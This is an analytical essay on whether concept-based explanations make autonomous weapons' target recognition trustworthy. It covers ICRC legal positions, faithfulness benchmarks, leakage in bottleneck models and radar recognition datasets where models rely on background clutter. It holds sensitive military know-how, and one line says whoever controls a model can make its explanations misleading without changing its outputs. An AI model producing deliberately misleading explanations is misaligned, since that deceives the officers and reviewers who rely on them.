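The village will differ from the test images in many ways, such as the height of the sun, the season, the number of people and the colour of the ground. Testers have to treat most of these differences as irrelevant, or they could never apply any result outside the test. Which differences are irrelevant depends on what the model relies on, so nobody can tell whether the village is like the test without knowing that. Philosophers raise a similar objection to reliabilism, known as the generality problem. The same process may be reliable when described as labelling vehicles and unreliable when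 described as labelling rigs on bare soil, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

Advocates of testing can answer that testers should photograph some rigs on bare soil. This would expose the fault without any explanation, provided somebody thinks of the soil. Testers can't try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 307,200 vehicles. Good experimental design can reduce the number considerably, but only if the testers make assumptions about which conditions matter together. If an explanation lists "bare soil", they can start with that condition.

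Wood would accept much of this. He writes that training can't include every scenario from every angle and in every type of weather, so AI systems will always be able to surprise people. He also thinks engineers should build in explanations as far as possible, because they help designers and troubleshooters. But he doubts their value to the people who deploy a system, so his argument, in its most careful form, is that the officer doesn't need explanations. The reply to him is strong on the separate question of whether testers can do without them.

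The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the reply a legal argument. If a user activates an autonomous weapon without knowing which objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. An officer who activates the drone without knowing whether rigs trigger it would break this rule. Extensive tests on rigs could show whether they do, but the ICRC asks for more. It compares using a system whose output people can't understand, predict or explain to "blind firing", and wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Wood would probably require only that people can predict the effects.

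### What the image leaves open

Reliable labelling does not make an attack lawful. As Wood notes, a system might find and hit enemy vehicles every time without ever taking account of the civilians next to them. An explanation of why the system labelled something an enemy vehicle would not account for those civilians either.

Under IHL, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even if the vehicle at the edge of the village is a launcher and the explanation is faithful, with every outline in the right place, the officer still has a lot to find out.

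The launcher's tubes and tracks don't show who has it now. They would look the same if its crew had abandoned it an hour ago or the officer's own side had captured it. Destroying the launcher offers no military advantage if friendly troops are about to drive it away, but it may if the launcher is abandoned and the enemy could recover it. The image might contain a clue, such as weeds growing through the tracks, but the officer would learn more from a radio call to the nearest unit.

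Then three people walk away from the vehicle with their arms in the air. A model could detect "raised arms" and outline all six arms, but the officer would still have to decide what the gesture means. There is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, even a white flag is treated as a wish to negotiate by the United States and Canada, but as surrender by France and Belgium. A soldier who puts down a weapon and raises both hands may also look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

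The expected civilian harm depends on who is inside the buildings, which the camera can't see, and on consequences that may occur far outside its view. Attackers have to count indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, with no fixed limit of time or distance. For example, if the explosion would break the pipe that carries water to the next village, the officer has to consider how the loss of water would affect people there a week later.

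The military advantage is even less visible. One launcher may be about to fire on a town, while an identical one has no missiles left and no prospect of getting more. The ICRC points out that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes as the wider military situation develops. In some cases, an attacker may also assess a strike as part of a larger attack. Destroying one radar may be worth little alone but a lot as part of an operation against a whole air defence system. An officer would have to learn this from a plan or a commander because a camera could not record it.

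### The ICRC's limits on targets

An autonomous weapon makes these problems worse, because its user must settle them before knowing what it will strike. The ICRC interprets the law as requiring anyone who activates such a weapon to make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That is realistic only if few relevant facts can change during that time.

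The facts that determine whether a person is a lawful target can change too quickly for concept-based explanations to be sufficient. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but whether they are doing so may depend on their reasons. For example, the ICRC says that a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is temporarily a lawful target if the aim is to help the enemy, but remains protected if the aim is personal gain. No sensor can detect that motive. The ICRC also warns that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender could leave no survivors, which may violate the ban on denying quarter.

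The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The 1997 landmine treaty is a precedent, since it banned mines designed to be set off by people but not those designed to be set off by vehicles. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes similar wording, under which no autonomous weapon could be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon with a target profile that represents a person. One reason given in the paper is that police forces, armed groups or terrorists might otherwise obtain such weapons.

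For objects, the ICRC would keep its restriction to military objectives by nature. Other targets are liable to change use and are harder to tell from civilian objects. A weapon that looks for the utility trucks an army has taken over may hit the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians.

This restriction would make a faithful concept explanation more useful, because a missile launcher's parts largely determine its legal status. But the ICRC also wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, which would rule out a patrol past the village. Explanations would therefore be most informative in places without civilians.

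### Dignity

ICRC (2026), an advocacy paper, separates the legal difficulties from the ethical problem that autonomous weapons effectively delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch often express this problem as an argument about dignity. They argue that a machine can't understand the value of a human life or what its loss means, and that a machine that selects a person to kill reduces that person to a pattern in its data.

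This objection applies even when a weapon makes no mistakes, so neither better accuracy nor a better explanation can answer it. Suppose a weapon killed a soldier and stored the concepts "rifle" and "helmet", each with a perfect outline. An investigator would know exactly why it fired, but nobody would have considered whether this particular soldier should die. A campaigner might even see the two outlines as evidence of what is wrong with such weapons.

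Wood doubts that delegation can be the real objection. Many missile defence systems can shoot down crewed aircraft without waiting for human approval, and critics of autonomous weapons rarely protest against them. Wood suggests that this is because such systems are necessarily defensive. Critics could accept that distinction or reply that those systems deserve more criticism than they get.

Ordinary artillery is a harder problem for the argument. A gunner who fires at a position ten kilometres away usually knows nothing about the people there and doesn't weigh their lives one by one. Campaigners have to explain why the gunner treats these people with more dignity than a drone does. They could say that the gunner, or the gunner's commander, at least decided to attack that position at that moment. If so, the argument is strongest against autonomous weapons that hunt people, and it has little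 force against an officer who studies one vehicle and decides whether to attack it. The patrolling drone is in between, because it selects vehicles but kills their crews.

### Informing a judgement

Supporters of concept explanations can point out that people also judge from images. Officers have long approved strikes using drone video that couldn't show them who was inside a building. The ICRC itself says that decisions about a person's status are already complex for humans. No single source has to settle them, because the law requires commanders to decide using information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. A map is useful even though it doesn't show who is at home, and an explanation can be useful in the same limited way if it helps the officer judge what the vehicle is.

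This reply is good for a decision-support system, which the ICRC's paper doesn't cover anyway, but it is weak for the patrolling drone. An explanation can inform a judgement only if somebody reads it before making the judgement, and at 11:30 nobody does. Devitt describes an uncrewed aircraft that normally identifies targets with the help of a human operator and separate intelligence. If it lost its communications and had only its own camera and software, that might not be enough to justify an attack, and the aircraft might have to withdraw. An explanation of what the software found in the image wouldn't replace the missing operator and intelligence.

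Even when a person is in charge, an explanation takes attention. An officer who has thirty seconds and spends twenty comparing cylinders with tubes has ten left to consider the houses, the people and the value of the target. A display that improves the officer's judgement about distinction could therefore worsen their judgement about proportionality.

### Where the sides part

The critics also have doubts about each of the four factual premises of the moderate case:

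| Premise | What critics expect |
|---|---|
| Explanations are faithful | Anything short enough to read will omit factors that matter |
| Models rely on the parts of real targets | Only tests and experience in similar conditions can show this |
| Operators reject more wrong labels | They trust the system too much and look less at everything else |
| Explanations are useful in review | They help engineers find faults but don't settle whether an attack was lawful |

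The first premise matters to nearly everyone, because testers can't use unfaithful explanations to decide which conditions are alike, and a handler who learns to read them is learning the wrong cues. The sharpest disagreement is about operators, since Wood expects explanations to help during development and possibly do harm in the field. There is more agreement about review. The ICRC wants reviewers to be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon before an army uses it, and Wood thinks explanations would speed up the search for faults afterwards.

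The argument from dignity doesn't depend on any of the four. Someone who believes that no machine should select a person to kill has no reason to change their mind if the explanations turn out to be faithful.

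## Whether the explanations report what the model computed

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model computed. Even if the outline marked "launch tubes" fits real tubes exactly, the model may have labelled the vehicle based on the clearing around it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare explanations with the model's computation.

### The gap between an explanation and a model

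Most methods for explaining a finished model reduce thousands of activations to a handful of concepts. Anyone who works out a label from those concepts is using a simpler model in place of the real one. Researchers call the simpler model a surrogate, and whatever it misses goes unexplained. On the officer's screen, the surrogate is a sum that leaves out the bare soil. It therefore gives a score of 0.60 and a probability of about 0.65, while the model gives 1.95 and 0.88.

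Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness by this gap. If φ(x) is the model's output for an image x, E(x) is the explanation, s is the surrogate that turns the explanation back into an output, and d is a measure of distance, then:

unfaithfulness = average of d(φ(x), s(E(x))) over the images x

Their definition covers every possible input, but testers can only check a set of test images. An explanation that is faithful for trucks in the test set may not be faithful for a drilling rig.

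The result also depends on the surrogate, because one with enough computing power can recover the right label from an explanation that no person could use. The surrogate stands for the mental work of someone trying to get from the explanation to the label, so Kumar and Ahuja want it to be as simple as possible.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Many researchers skip the surrogate and test an explanation by deletion. Software removes concepts from the image or the activations, starting with the one ranked most important, and records how quickly the model's performance falls. Removing the tubes from the launcher image lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.59, while removing the tracks lowers it only to 0.81, so an explanation that ranks the tubes first scores better on this test. An insertion test starts with a blank image or with all concepts at zero, adds the concepts back in the same order,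 and records how quickly performance rises.

Kumar and Ahuja have two objections to deletion tests. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept. Some tests paint its pixels grey, others replace them with generated background, and others set a number inside the model to zero. The model might respond to a grey rectangle on the back of a vehicle as it would to a tarpaulin, and setting one concept to zero may disturb others. Second, deletion produces images or activations unlike any in training, where neural networks behave unpredictably, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the tubes are missing. Insertion tests probably have the same problem, since they start from images even less like those in training.

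These objections apply to artificial deletions. If a tester instead covers the tubes of a real launcher with a tarpaulin, the model gets an image it could also receive in the field.

### What the 2026 benchmark found

Two earlier measures did use surrogates. The one introduced with the ICE method rebuilds the model's activations from the concepts, then passes them through the model's last layer. The one introduced with ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network to do the rebuilding. Neither uses the importance figures that users see next to each concept, and both check only one label per image.

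Kumar and Ahuja, whose paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, propose a measure called SURF. Its surrogate multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results, for every label the model can give. SURF then reports two errors. One is the average difference between the surrogate's scores and the model's. The other compares probabilities:

probability error = ½ × sum of |p − p̂| over all labels

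Here p is the model's probability for a label and p̂ is the surrogate's. The error is 0 if they give every label the same probability and 1 if they put all their probability on different labels. For the launcher, the error is ½ × (0.23 + 0.23) = 0.23, even though the model and the surrogate both choose "launcher".

To find out which measures work, they ran them on explanations whose quality they already knew. One was exact, because they built it from the weights of the model's last layer. They then randomised the importance figures, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should report no error for the exact explanation and large errors for the random ones. These were the probability errors:

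| Measure | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random importances at all. ConceptSHAP's measure rated a meaningless explanation as far more faithful than an exact one, because its network had about a million adjustable parameters and could learn to recover the labels from random concepts. The test also showed a weakness in a popular measure, the share of images for which the surrogate and the model choose the same label. SURF's surrogate still chose the model's label 97.5% of the time with random importances.

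They then compared seven methods that discover concepts automatically, allowing each five concepts per label. The main test used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, that sorts photographs into 101 classes of object:

| Method | Same label as the model | Score error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
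| ICE | 98.9% | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 3.28 | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 3.40 | 0.932 |

CRAFT's probability error was almost the same as that of a completely random explanation, and even the best method was off by about a fifth of the probability on average. On a second task, predicting attributes of faces, only ICE, MCD and the sparse autoencoder did clearly better than chance. On a third, estimating people's ages, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the object test on two other networks, the autoencoder's probability error was 0.226 for one and 0.567 for the other, so an army can't assume that a method that worked on one recogniser will work on another.

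They give two main reasons for the errors. Most of the methods look for a label's concepts only in images with that label, so concepts found on launchers, for example, are a poor basis for reconstructing the scores of anything else. Some methods also assign part of the score to an unnamed remainder that users never see. As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse. An earlier deletion test had suggested that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD, but SURF confirmed this only when both used few concepts.

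SURF is a harsh test for some of these methods. CRAFT's importance figure, for example, is a share of variance and wasn't designed to be multiplied by other values and summed. An officer may also not care whether an explanation reproduces the scores of a hundred other labels, though explaining why the model chose "launcher" over "drilling rig" does require the scores of both. The measure works only on a model's last layer, and the benchmark left out concept relevance propagation, CE-FAM and bottleneck models. The results are strong evidence that several well-known kinds of explanation omit much of what the model computed, but not that every kind does.

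Designers could reduce the damage by displaying the remainder. If the screen listed "launch tubes +1.60, tracked chassis +0.50, other +1.35", the officer would at least see that much of the score had no stated reason.

### The images that define a concept

Methods such as TCAV learn what "launch tubes" means from a separate set of labelled images, often called a probe dataset. In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the choice of probe dataset can greatly change the explanation. They used two probe datasets to explain the same model, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A simple method explained "hockey arena" by a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when it used one dataset, and by a plaything and a road when it used the other.

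The labels for the model's internal units also depended on the dataset. Of 123 units, 60 got a very different label from the second dataset. One unit was labeled "pool table" using one dataset and "horse" using the other. For TCAV, the directions that the two datasets gave for the same 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet each direction was good at detecting its concept in its own dataset. Similarly, the directions for "launch tubes" learned from parade photographs and from drone video could be almost unrelated in the same model.

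They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the labels they were supposed to explain. On a scale where 100 is perfect, "bathroom" scored 43.3, while the concepts meant to explain it scored lower, with "toilet" at 39.9, "shower" at 18.8 and "screen door" at 9.6. The median score was 7.6 for the concepts in that collection and 37.5 for the scenes. For bird photographs, it was 2.3 for the attributes and 65.9 for the species. A model that recognises bathrooms better than showers may well be recognising bathrooms by something else. The researchers measured difficulty by training simple classifiers on another network's activations, so their result casts doubt on the explanations but does not prove them wrong. They recommended using concepts that are easier to learn than the label, and a probe dataset similar to the model's own training images.

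Later work turned the advice about datasets into something testers can measure. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied bottlenecks that engineers add to a finished model. They used drawings of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every concept and the correct rule for deriving labels from them. When the software learned the concepts from images like those in the task, the correct rule labelled 100% of the drawings correctly. When it learned them from very different images, such as abstract patterns, the rule labelled only 21% correctly. Yet a classifier trained on the same faulty concept scores still reached 100%, because it had learned to use whatever information the scores contained. On ordinary photographs, random concepts did about as well as meaningful ones if there were enough of them. A bottleneck's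 accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that its concepts mean what their names suggest.

Their remedy is to train another classifier to distinguish the probe images from the task images. If its error rate is e, the estimated distance between the two sets is:

distance ≈ 2 × (1 − 2e)

The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and 2 if it never makes a mistake. In the experiments, the distance had a correlation above 0.9 with concept errors on new images. Calculating it requires no concept labels for the task images, so an army could compare its parade photographs with drone footage before trusting any explanation based on the photographs. The method assumes that "launch tubes" means the same thing in both sets.

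Many engineers now avoid probe datasets by letting a vision-language model supply the concept labels, which creates a different problem if the model's mistakes follow a pattern. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped a quarter of the true labels at random, the errors largely cancelled out, and the correct rule still reached 98%. It reached 54% with labels from CLIP and only 4%, barely above guessing, with labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. Grounding DINO still got 85% of the individual concept values right, but most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so a model that rarely detects anything gets most values right. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, so simple shapes on a white background may be especially hard for it, and infrared images of vehicles may be unfamiliar too.

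### Concept scores that carry more than their names

In a bottleneck model, nothing is missing between the concept scores and the label, but the scores can still mislead through leakage, the extra information they may carry. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about the label y is its entropy H(y). If c is the true value of a concept and ĉ is the model's score for it, then:

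leakage = I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y), or 0 if this is negative

Suppose half the vehicles in a test set are launchers, so that H(y) is 1 bit. Tubes are visible on 80% of the launchers, and 20% of the other vehicles carry something that annotators marked as tubes. Knowing whether tubes are present gives about 0.28 bits of information about the label. If the decimals of the model's score perfectly separate launchers from the other vehicles, the score gives the full bit, and the leakage is 0.72, meaning that most of the score's information about the label has nothing to do with tubes.

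Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, which should have been harmless, one model was unaffected, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than a label predictor trained on true values. The second model's training had put a tenth as much weight on getting the concepts right as the first's, and its label depended on details of the scores that the true values did not contain. An officer who replaced a wrong concept with the right one in such a model could therefore make its label less accurate.

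Putting more weight on the concepts reduced leakage in their experiments but never removed it. Leakage also grew when the list of concepts was incomplete or the scores could hold more detail than a yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) criticizes newer models for a similar problem. They represent each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves even more room for other information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives leakage scores from one training run of each design. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts its label from the image instead of its concepts, so the low score is no reason to trust its explanation.

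Engineers can prevent leakage by training the concept predictor without access to the labels and passing on only a yes or no for each concept. This lowers accuracy, though often not by much. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, an ordinary bottleneck labelled 67.5% of bird photographs correctly and a yes-or-no version 67.3%. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, the figures were 39.3% and 38.0%. The paper's design keeps the yes-or-no concepts but also learns which ones tend to occur together. It reached 72.4% on the birds and 40.0% on the other set, and the paper reports no sign of leakage. If the officer marks "launch tubes" as absent, such a model also lowers its estimate for parts that usually appear with them. The officer may then have fewer corrections to make, but the model also changes concepts that the officer hasn't checked.

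*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another fix, which is to restrict which concepts each label may depend on. An army could prevent its model from using "bare soil" to predict "launcher", but the score for "launch tubes" might still carry information about the soil.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage need not make a model less interpretable or stop experts from correcting it. No list of concepts is ever complete, and a model restricted to the listed concepts will make more mistakes. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examined two conditions that were supposed to make leakage harmless. Roughly, the extra information has to be complete, and each concept's own information has to stay in that concept's score. They proved that a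 model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still perform much worse when someone corrects its concepts.

Their main concern is an expert who corrects only some of the mistakes, as a busy officer would. Suppose the launcher model is given an image of a drilling rig on bare soil. It wrongly detects launch tubes, which add 1.60 to the score, and a crane hook, which subtracts 1.80. With 1.35 for the soil and a bias of −1.50, the score is −0.35, so the label is correctly "not a launcher". The officer notices that there is no hook and removes it. The score rises to 1.45, and the label becomes "launcher" with a probability of 0.81. The officer's correction was accurate, but the hook error had been offsetting the launch-tube error.

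Verghese and colleagues found that such harm was associated with incomplete lists of concepts. They reduced it considerably by penalising a model during training whenever correcting one more concept made its output worse. The penalty makes harmful corrections rarer but does not rule them out, so testers would still have to try partial corrections on the finished launcher model.

### Pixels outside the outline

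An outline also implies that the concept score came from the area inside it. Even if "launch tubes" does raise the score and the outline does fit the tubes, the concept score may have come partly from outside it. Later layers combine information from a wide area, and in a vision transformer from the whole image, so the activation at the cylinders' position can also reflect the clearing.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested this by covering parts of photographs. If a model bases its score for a bird's tail colour on the tail, covering the tail should change that score a lot, and covering an unrelated part should hardly change it. On the bird photographs, covering the relevant part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the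 tail's colour with the tail hidden, because it could infer the colour from the body or head. The difference was somewhat larger for photographs of everyday scenes, at 0.144 against 0.095. A bottleneck model whose concepts came from a language model and CLIP showed practically no difference on the birds.

Some colours tend to occur together on birds, so a model can learn to predict one from another. Raman and colleagues proved that if concepts are correlated strongly enough, a model can predict one of them accurately without using the part of the image it refers to. They also found that models can be influenced by other parts of the image when concepts aren't correlated. They tested this with images of squares and triangles in which the shape in one place revealed nothing about the shape in another. The models predicted every concept perfectly, but the researchers could change a concept's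 score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks, by altering only pixels outside its region. They chose the alterations to change the score as much as possible, so ordinary variation in the background would have less effect.

Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores more stable across ordinary images. For launchers, the training images would show tubes on wheeled as well as tracked vehicles, and on grass as well as soil. Two standard ways of making networks more robust worked much less well against the deliberate alterations, at least without a loss of accuracy.

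A high intersection over union with a mask drawn by a person does not rule any of this out, because it doesn't show whether the pixels inside the outline produced the concept score. An investigator who has only the outline could conclude that the model mistook pipes for tubes when it was responding to the ground beneath them.

All these faults can arise by accident, but someone who controls a model can also make its explanations misleading without changing its outputs.

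### What bottlenecks and minimal sets guarantee

Supporters of concept explanations can reply that most of the bad results concern loose approximations, and that stricter methods exist. Kumar and Ahuja write that a model with the explanation built in needs no separate check of faithfulness. This is true of the step from the concept scores to the label, because only the scores can affect the label in a bottleneck model with no side channel around the concepts. But the design doesn't guarantee anything about the step from the image to the scores, where leakage, wrong names and stray pixels come in.

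The minimal sets described by Canizales and colleagues have a different strength, because they are claims about cause and effect inside the model. But the guarantee depends on the list of concepts and the method of erasing them. If "bare soil" isn't on the list, no set can contain it. Erasing one concept should leave the others unchanged, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not. Their software also translates the model's activations into CLIP's and back, and any translation error affects the result.

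The results depend heavily on the erasure method. On car images that one network had labelled correctly, the same search procedure found an average of 548 sufficient sets per image with one method and 92 with another. A third method produced none within the time allowed. On some networks, one of the methods often changed the label before it had erased anything, so the researchers had to drop it. Erasure is a kind of deletion, so the objection about unfamiliar activations also applies.

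| Type of explanation | What it guarantees | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions that add up to the score | No part of the score is missing | The last layer only multiplies and adds, and the display includes the remainder |
| Ordinary bottleneck | The label depends on the image only through the concept scores | There is no side channel |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck | The concepts pass on no hidden detail about the label | The concept predictor learned without the labels |
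| Minimal set | The set keeps or changes the label | The list is adequate, erasure and translation are accurate, and restoring a concept never moves the model away from its original label |

These are real advantages, especially for testers. A yes-or-no bottleneck would have prevented the decimals of the "launch tubes" score from carrying information about the clearing. But the concept predictor could still output "yes" because of the clearing if most of the launchers with visible tubes in its training images stood in clearings. None of the four guarantees that a concept's name is right or that the evidence for it lies inside the outline.

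### A measurement for a fielded recogniser

The experiments above used birds, rooms, faces, household objects and geometric shapes, with a few satellite images. An army would have to test its own launcher model, with the explanation software and sensor its officers use, to know whether that model's explanations are faithful.

The most informative test would use pairs of images of real vehicles that differ in one respect. Testers could film a launcher with its tubes exposed and then under a tarpaulin, or put a rack of drill pipe where the tubes had been. They could also film the same vehicle on bare soil and on grass. They would use the explanation of the first image to calculate how the model's score should change, then run the model on the second image and compare the actual change with the predicted one.

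In the launcher case, the screen shows only tubes and tracks, so someone relying on it would expect the score to stay the same when the vehicle moves from soil to grass. The score would actually fall from 1.95 to 0.60, and this error of 1.35 would reveal that the screen omits a concept, even though the label would not change. Comparing the two images would also test the outline. If the score for "launch tubes" changed while the tubes looked the same, that score must depend on pixels elsewhere in the image.

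Moving a vehicle also changes the light and the angle, so testers would need several images of each arrangement to measure how much those changes alone affect the score. They would have to report results separately for vehicles that the model mislabels, because good explanations of a thousand easy launchers could hide bad explanations of a few rigs. They should also test randomised explanations in the same way. If the real explanations predicted the changes no better than the random ones, the officer would learn nothing about the model from them.

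As with the 300 civilian vehicles, if a test of 300 independent pairs found no serious errors, it would bound the rate of such errors at about 1% for similar vehicles and terrain. The army would have to decide before the test which errors count as serious. An explanation should fail if it leaves out a concept capable of changing the label, but one that gets the size of a change slightly wrong may still be useful to an officer.

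## Whether target recognition models rely on the parts people would name

Even a faithful explanation will include a launcher's tubes and tracks only if the model uses them to recognise it. If the model relies on the ground instead, the explanation would show that, and the army would learn that it shouldn't use the model. Much of the published evidence on what target recognition software relies on comes from radar, where engineers have worked on the problem for decades.

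### From templates to neural networks

Early software compared images with stored examples. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, describe a system that pointed image analysts to possible targets in radar images. A detector picked out candidate spots, and further steps measured their features and discarded the unlikely ones. A classifier then compared each remaining spot with templates, which are stored pictures of known vehicles:

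error = average of (image brightness − template brightness)² over the pixels

The system gave each image the label of the template with the smallest error. An engineer could lay the image next to the template and see where they differed. But a template is only a pattern of bright and dark pixels, so the engineer could do this without naming any part of the vehicle.

Model-based systems started from a description of the vehicle itself. Verly (1989), in *Machine Intelligence Technology for Automatic Target Recognition*, describes an experimental one at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. In the 1990s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory built another in a programme called Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, or MSTAR. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998), in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic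 target recognition*, name its four modules as predict, extract, match and search. They worked roughly like this:

1. Search proposes a hypothesis, such as a T-72 tank facing north-east.
2. Predict uses a stored model of the tank to calculate how it would look to the radar in that position.
3. Extract finds the corresponding features in the actual image.
4. Match compares the two, and search uses the result to choose the next hypothesis.

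An engineer who doubted a label could check which echoes the software had expected from the turret and whether the image contained them. Wissinger, Ristroph and colleagues (1999), in *MSTAR's extensible search engine and model-based inferencing toolkit*, wanted the software to handle vehicles in any pose and configuration, and large differences between vehicles of the same type. But someone had to model all of that variation, and a prediction for an uncovered launcher would not match one under a tarpaulin.

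Neural networks learn from labelled images, so engineers no longer have to write down how a vehicle looks. Networks also raised accuracy on the standard benchmark to about 99%. But engineers no longer have a list of the parts a model is expected to use, and a network can use anything that separates the labels in its training images.

### What radar records

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. An aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies and records the echoes. Larger antennas give sharper images, so software combines the echoes from many points along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them. The timing of the echoes shows where the reflecting surfaces are, and the brightness of a pixel shows how much energy came back from that spot.

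In a radar image, a surface looks bright if it sends the pulse back towards the radar. Sloping armour reflects most of the pulse elsewhere and may look dark. Two plates that meet at a right angle, or three that form an inside corner, send it straight back. The brightest point on a tank could therefore be the corner between a storage box and the hull, while the gun barrel hardly shows. Tall parts appear shifted towards the radar because their echoes arrive early, and the vehicle casts a dark shadow on the ground behind it. If the vehicle turns a few degrees, some bright points vanish and others appear.

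Parts that are obvious in a photograph can be hard to find in a radar image. A smooth, closed launch tube reflects radar strongly from the side and weakly from most other directions. A rack of steel pipes would do much the same. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, only a well-trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between these images. An officer could check the words "launch tubes" by zooming in on a video, but may be unable to check them on radar.

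### The MSTAR benchmark

The programme's images have stayed in use longer than its software. The public MSTAR dataset has 14,557 images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, but no missile launcher or drilling rig. Each vehicle stands on grass in the centre of its image. More than half of the studies on radar ATR still use the dataset, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

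Under the standard condition, researchers train a network on radar images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, meaning that the radar was 17 degrees above the horizon as seen from the vehicle, and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. The change in angle is very small, and most of the public images come from the same location. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, reached 99.1% accuracy with a modern convolutional network.

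Extended conditions change more, and *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) lists steeper angles of 30 and 45 degrees, different versions of the same vehicle, and added noise. The public images lack some vehicles at the steeper angles, so those tests cover only three or four types. A network can score well on so few types even if it has learned little about any of them.

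Liu and colleagues built a larger dataset, ATRNet-STAR, to replace MSTAR. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles. Shaya used it to measure the effect of depression angle while holding the number of training images constant. Accuracy was between 71% and 89% at the angles used in training. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Training on more angles didn't help if the total number of images stayed the same.

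A truck has the same cab and wheels from every angle, but the networks had evidently learned how each truck looks to radar from particular directions, and what they learned carried over poorly to other directions.

### Recognition without the vehicle

Radar researchers have known since 2004 that scores on the MSTAR dataset may depend heavily on the background around the vehicle and its shadow, which they call "clutter". Schumacher and Rosenbach showed that year that several recognition methods did well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared.

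Shaya repeated the test on newer data with a simple design. One set of networks trained and took the test with a black square over the vehicle, and another with everything outside the square black:

| Images | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard condition | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
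| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR test without vehicles, the square covered 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image. The model still named the right vehicle almost three times out of four from the remaining frame of grass, which was 16 pixels wide. Shaya also checked whether the square's position revealed the type of vehicle in ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are often off-centre. A network that received only the position scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the accuracy.

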